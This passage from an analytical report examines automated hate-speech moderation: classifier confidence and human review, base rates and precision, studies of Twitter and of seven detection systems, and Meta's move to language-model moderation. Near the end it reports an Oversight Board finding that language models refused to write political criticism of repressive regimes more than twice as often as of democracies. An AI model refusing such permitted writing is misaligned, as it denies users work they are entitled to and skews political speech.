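Suppose a model mislabels 150 of 1,000 posts, and moderators have time to check 200. An expert who relabelled some of the TikTok comments agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them overall, but on only 72% of those that had divided the crowd. The results below apply these rates to the moderators.

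| Model's confidence | Errors among the 200 posts sent | Errors in them after review | Errors in all 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls when it is wrong | 120 | 56 | 86 |
| Has nothing to do with its errors | 30 | 23 | 143 |

If the posts the classifier is least certain about are also the ones people disagree on, as in the first row, routing them to moderators removes 64 errors. In the second row, the moderators do the same amount of work but remove seven errors.

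Published results suggest that real detectors are often too confident. Classifiers that Hakimi and colleagues trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 0.90. The range was 11% to 30% after training on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% after training on Qwen3.5's. One comment reads, in translation, "We take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by an emoji suggesting sarcasm and by *Leitkultur*, a term associated with demands that immigrants assimilate. The comment could be mocking tolerance or assimilation. Classifiers trained on each of the three sets of labels chose the reading that the annotators had rejected, with confidence of 0.88 to 0.94.

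Routing could still work when a classifier is highly confident in its errors, as long as it is even more confident when it is right, because only the ranking matters. The platform could then raise the threshold or route the least certain fifth of posts. Hakimi and colleagues don't report how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. However, GPT-5.6 Terra was only slightly better than chance at ranking Arabic comments by how likely they were to divide people.

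Disagreement between models can also trigger human review. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), three LLMs classified comments from an unfamiliar culture using background notes that GPT-4o had written. If all three agreed, their label stood. Otherwise, the comment went to human moderators, who were not from that culture. Accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.78.

Patel and colleagues examined 260 tweets that this method would have missed because all eight of their models had given them the same wrong label. They classed 25% of these as quotations or news reports and 6% as sarcasm. Some false positives came from typos that turned "likes" into a slur for Jewish people. In other cases, the reference label depended on an image, link or reply that the original annotators could open but the models could not. Without that material, moderators would also have to guess.

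### Which remedy suits which construction

| Construction | Most promising remedy | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Ask explicitly about sarcasm and the writer's attitude, and supply the title or thread | Metin and Keküllüoğlu leave open whether context helps with sarcastic hate |
| Rhetorical questions | State the implied claim, then judge that claim | *SoftHateBench* supports this for implicit hostility in general, not for questions in particular |
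| Reported speech | Ask whether the writer promotes or condemns the quoted words, and write the exception into the policy | Quotations and news reports were still common among the errors that all of Patel's models shared |
| Ungrammatical text | Use a stronger model, or train on the dialect or language concerned | Telling models to ignore noise didn't help with Danish comments |

The table omits splitting the question because this remedy mainly reduced errors caused by a post's topic. It might help with sincere questions about immigration, but rhetorical questions about the border are a reason not to rely on it.

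*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* argues that forcing a detector to look up background knowledge for every post can add irrelevant material that hides sarcasm. It proposes treating different kinds of implicit hate differently, but a detector would then have to identify the kind first, which can introduce errors. The five-step prompt avoids this problem by running the same checks on every post, but it requires a longer answer each time.

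## Evidence from moderation in use

Test sets contain a much higher proportion of hateful or offensive text than platforms do. About 69% of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, and 28% of OLID's test tweets are offensive. Hateful posts are so rare on a platform that a detector with fairly low error rates can still flag as many non-hateful posts as hateful ones.

### Why rare offences lead to wrong flags

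Suppose users write 100,000 posts, of which 2,000 are hateful, 1,000 quote or report hate harmlessly, and 97,000 are ordinary. A detector catches 90% of the hateful posts but wrongly flags 70% of the posts that quote or report hate and 1% of the ordinary ones.

| Kind of post | Posts | Flagged | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Quotes or reports hate | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
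| Ordinary | 97,000 | 970 | 96,030 |
| All | 100,000 | 3,470 | 98,130 |

The detector is 98.1% accurate, hardly better than a program that never flags anything, which would be 98% accurate. Only 52% of the detector's flags are correct. Posts that contain quotations make up 1% of all posts but account for 42% of the wrongful flags.

The hypothetical detector handles quotation about as badly as Llama 3 8B did on HateCheck under the definition most favourable to that model. If it handled quotation as well as MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which wrongly flagged about 16% of HateCheck's quoted hate, quoting posts would account for only 14% of the wrongful flags. But the share of correct flags would rise only to 61%, because the detector would still wrongly flag 970 ordinary posts.

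Real platforms probably contain less hate than this. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) started from all 375 million public tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022. Native speakers labelled 540,000 of them using Twitter's policy on hateful conduct, with three people labelling each tweet. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were both hateful and violent. That is still about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in those languages.

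At that rate, 100,000 posts would contain 290 hateful ones. If quoting posts were again half as common as hateful ones, 19% of the invented detector's flags would be right. For 90% of its flags to be right while it caught 90% of the hateful posts, it could wrongly flag at most 29 of the other 99,710 posts, or about 3 in 10,000.

### Detection and enforcement on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective API, several open classifiers and GPT-5.1, a language model from late 2025, on their tweets. No cutoff gave any classifier both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision.

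When hate is this rare, even a model that recognises it well can have low precision. GPT-5.1 also gave each tweet only a label, without a score, so the team could not make it stricter by raising a threshold. Models from later in 2026 may do better.

Ordinary offensive language was the main cause of false positives. Of the 0.5% of tweets that the best classifiers scored as most hateful, 38% were profane or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. The classifiers also misjudged tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, and others that depended on context or spelling. The problems with quotation and spelling that appear in functional tests therefore also occur in ordinary traffic.

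The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at labelling them. About half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. At that rate, a moderator who reviewed the 3,200 highest-scoring posts out of 100,000 would find roughly 145 hateful ones, or one in every 22, compared with one in 345 if the posts were picked at random.

Twitter apparently made little use of this. When the team checked again five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than comparable neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely, but hateful tweets were hardly more likely to have disappeared. Several tweets that openly called for mass violence against protected groups were still up, which subtle language cannot explain. However, the sample contained only 60 violent hateful tweets, so the team could have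 detected only a large difference in how Twitter treated them.

The team then simulated a system in which moderators review the highest-ranked tweets first, giving priority to those that attract the most engagement. With the numbers of moderators the platform had reported, this would have prevented 24.5% of users' exposure to hate. English, French and German users would have seen a meaningful reduction, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have remained "effectively unmoderated". Preventing 80% of exposure would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English alone and 7.9% for all eight languages.

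Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. This is convincing for hate in general, but less so for sarcastic hate. If a classifier gives sarcastic insults low scores, they end up far down the queue, and moderators would have to read a great many harmless posts to reach them. The half of the hateful tweets outside the top 3.2% may well include a disproportionate number of sarcastic ones.

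### Seven systems on the same sentences

A platform's results also depend on which detector it uses. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), a University of Pennsylvania study, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial English sentences. The systems were two dedicated moderation services (from OpenAI and Mistral), four general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective API. Stronger models have since replaced the four general ones.

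Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase. It could then end there or continue with one of 70 calls to hostility or action, such as a demand to exclude the group. The paper gives the number of hateful phrases as 55, but its total fits 54:

2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500

The other sentences were positive or neutral. Every group appeared with every phrase, so the rest of the wording could not explain differences between groups.

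Each system gave a sentence a score from 0 to 1. Over all the hateful sentences, the average ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. These are the averages for two of the groups:

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
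| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

The seven systems' averages had a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Fasching and Lelkes conclude that the choice of system "fundamentally determines" how a sentence is classified.

The averages are weak support for this because the systems use different scales. Mistral's service flagged sentences that scored above 0.629, and OpenAI's flagged those that scored about 0.40 or higher. If both gave a sentence 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it, but both would flag a sentence that scored 0.45 on OpenAI's scale and 0.65 on Mistral's. Perspective scores toxicity rather than hate speech, and it doesn't decide whether to flag a sentence.

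Some of the disagreement also concerns policy. Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see how each one understood the term. OpenAI's service may have scored the two groups so differently because religion is a protected characteristic and being "woke" is not. The language models might disagree less if a platform supplied its own policy.

Positive sentences with slurs provide much stronger evidence. Claude gave sentences such as "All [slur] are great people", with racial slurs, scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave them scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Even the highest of OpenAI's scores is far below its cutoff, so the systems differ in their decisions as well as their scores. Whether such a sentence is offensive depends on who writes it, and none of the systems had that information. A platform that switched from one system to the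 other would in effect change its rule on slurs, possibly without noticing.

Mistral's service also gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03 or less. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives, but a platform that bans praise of hate groups would want those sentences flagged.

The study measures whether systems agree. It can't show which of them is right because it doesn't compare their decisions on individual sentences with human judgments. Its templates also contain no deliberate sarcasm, reported speech or dialect. It does show that one system's error rate doesn't represent "AI moderation" as a whole.

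### Meta's move to language models

The largest current experiment in automated moderation is at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that supply its human reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models.

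Meta seems to have shifted moderation to AI quickly. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review. Meta planned to have AI handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year.

Meta announced that, in tests, its new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also reported that the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut user reports of impersonation by over 80% for the most impersonated celebrities. None of these results concerned hate speech or insults.

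Meta also said that the systems can adapt to slang, code words and niche subcultures, and that they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of around 80 languages. Covering a language doesn't guarantee accurate moderation in it, as PolyGuard's poor results in Arabic and romanised Hindi showed. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) illustrates the "nuances" its systems had found with a fake shop that used a real sporting-goods logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Combining several clues to spot such a shop is useful, but it is a very different task from working out whom a sarcastic post is mocking.

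On the same page, Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys a system only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods. It says people still write the policies and make the final decision when users appeal the loss of an account.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises complaints from Meta employees about the company's content moderation, which *The Guardian* published on November 25, 2026. Staff said that the AI systems had trouble with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

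Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users can appeal.

The employees described the system in actual use, which a test before deployment can't fully reproduce. They are also well placed to know that appeals have slowed or that a team has disappeared. But they see the cases that go wrong and have no obvious way to count the ones that go right, so their accounts can't establish whether the AI makes more mistakes than the reviewers it replaced, who also took down harmless posts. Some of the harm they describe comes from staff cuts and would have happened whatever software Meta used.

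Meta's figures compare AI with people directly, unlike the employees' accounts, but they are averages. Meta didn't specify in its statement which policies, languages or kinds of mistake they cover. If human reviewers made 1,000 mistakes, for example, and 100 of them involved posts that quote hate to condemn it, an average would not show how many were of that kind.

| Kind of post | Reviewers' mistakes | AI's mistakes |
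|---|---|---|
| Quotes hate to condemn it | 100 | 195 |
| Everything else | 900 | 675 |
| All | 1,000 | 870 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but almost twice as many on quoted hate speech. A system could likewise make fewer mistakes overall but more on Arabic or Hindi text, so Meta's figures and the employees' complaints can both be true.

Results may vary this much, because the overall gains of 13% and 10% are far smaller than those Meta announced for sexual solicitation in March. If the tests are comparable, other areas must have improved much less or got worse. But the tests took place at different times and Meta may have counted mistakes differently, so they may not be comparable.

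The human standard may also be low. Tonneau and colleagues cite leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021. A 10% improvement on that figure would raise it to 5.5%.

### Outside assessments

The Oversight Board, a body of 20 experts whose decisions on individual posts are binding on Meta, responded within days of the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data. But they warned that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language", and urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

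The co-chairs base the warning on experience and give no figures. The Board sees disputed decisions from many countries, so its experience is relevant, but much of it predates the systems that Meta was announcing. The 2025 tests of sarcastic posts suggest that "struggle" is too broad a word for the best recent models, at least when the sarcasm is clear from the text.

The Oversight Board's first evaluation of language models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), covered models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026), the models refused to generate political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones. These refusal rates can't serve as error rates for moderation, because a model that refuses to write a satirical poem about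 a dictator might still classify one correctly.

Civil-society groups have focused on staff cuts. APC, an international network of digital-rights organisations, notes in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) that Meta's 8,000 layoffs in May included people from the teams that deal with abuse. It argues that users in the Global South will suffer most, because online abuse there has led to offline persecution before.

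APC cites X after Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter as evidence of what can happen. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that the use of derogatory terms rose by 58% for gay men and by 62% for transgender people. The parallel is loose because X cut its safety staff but also reinstated suspended accounts and changed its attitude to moderation, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of losing reviewers, let alone of replacing them with AI. Counts of derogatory terms, like word lists, may also include harmless uses. The Twitter simulation better supports APC's concern about languages, since a large reduction in exposure required roughly 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

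### The error rates that platforms publish

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives global precision as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct, which Meta estimates by having people review a sample of the content it has acted against (*Precision*, 2025). About nine in every hundred enforcement actions on Facebook were therefore mistakes.

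Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a more favourable figure, reporting that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items users produced in a quarter. That is fewer than 100 million for every 100 billion items. The two figures are compatible because the earlier one divides the mistakes by removals and this one divides them by everything posted. In the same way, the invented detector at the start of this section was wrong in 48% of its flags but wrongly flagged only 1.7% of all posts.

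Meta's precision of 91% is much higher than any Tonneau and colleagues found for hate on Twitter, but it covers most kinds of enforcement, including removals for scams and nudity, which are probably easier to judge. If hate speech made up 2% of the removals and half of those were mistakes, a precision of 92% on everything else would still give an average of 91%. Precision also leaves out the posts that Meta missed, so it doesn't measure how much sarcastic abuse stays up.

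The closest figure for missed posts is prevalence, Meta's estimate of how common violating content is. The hateful-conduct section of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers prevalence, as well as how much content Meta acted on, how much of that it found before anyone reported it, and appeals. The prevalence estimate depends on the reviewers who label the sample. When Meta changed its reviewers' training in late 2025, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%.

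Meta said in March that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence too. If the measuring system misses the same sarcastic insults as the moderating system, they go uncounted, and measured prevalence falls without any improvement for users. Meta could guard against this by having people label part of the sample independently.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish more than Meta's global reports contain, namely indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, which the largest platforms must break down by official EU language. These figures could help test part of the employees' complaint, for example by showing whether errors in Polish or Greek rose relative to English after the change, but they don't cover Arabic, Hindi or Turkish, which are not official EU languages. If a platform bases its error rate on successful appeals, the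 rate will also exclude users who never appealed.

Meta doesn't break down any of the figures above by sarcasm, quotation or dialect, and the Digital Services Act doesn't require it to. Breaking down wrongful removals this way would take fairly little extra work, because Meta's labellers already read a sample of the removed posts and could also record whether each one quotes somebody, is sarcastic or uses a dialect. If 1% of removals involved quotation, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 such posts, enough to estimate their error rate to within about ten percentage points.

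Missed posts would be much harder to count. In the main Twitter sample, annotators read 240,000 randomly chosen tweets and found 706 hateful ones. If 5% of those were sarcastic, the sample would contain only about 35 sarcastic hateful tweets across eight languages.
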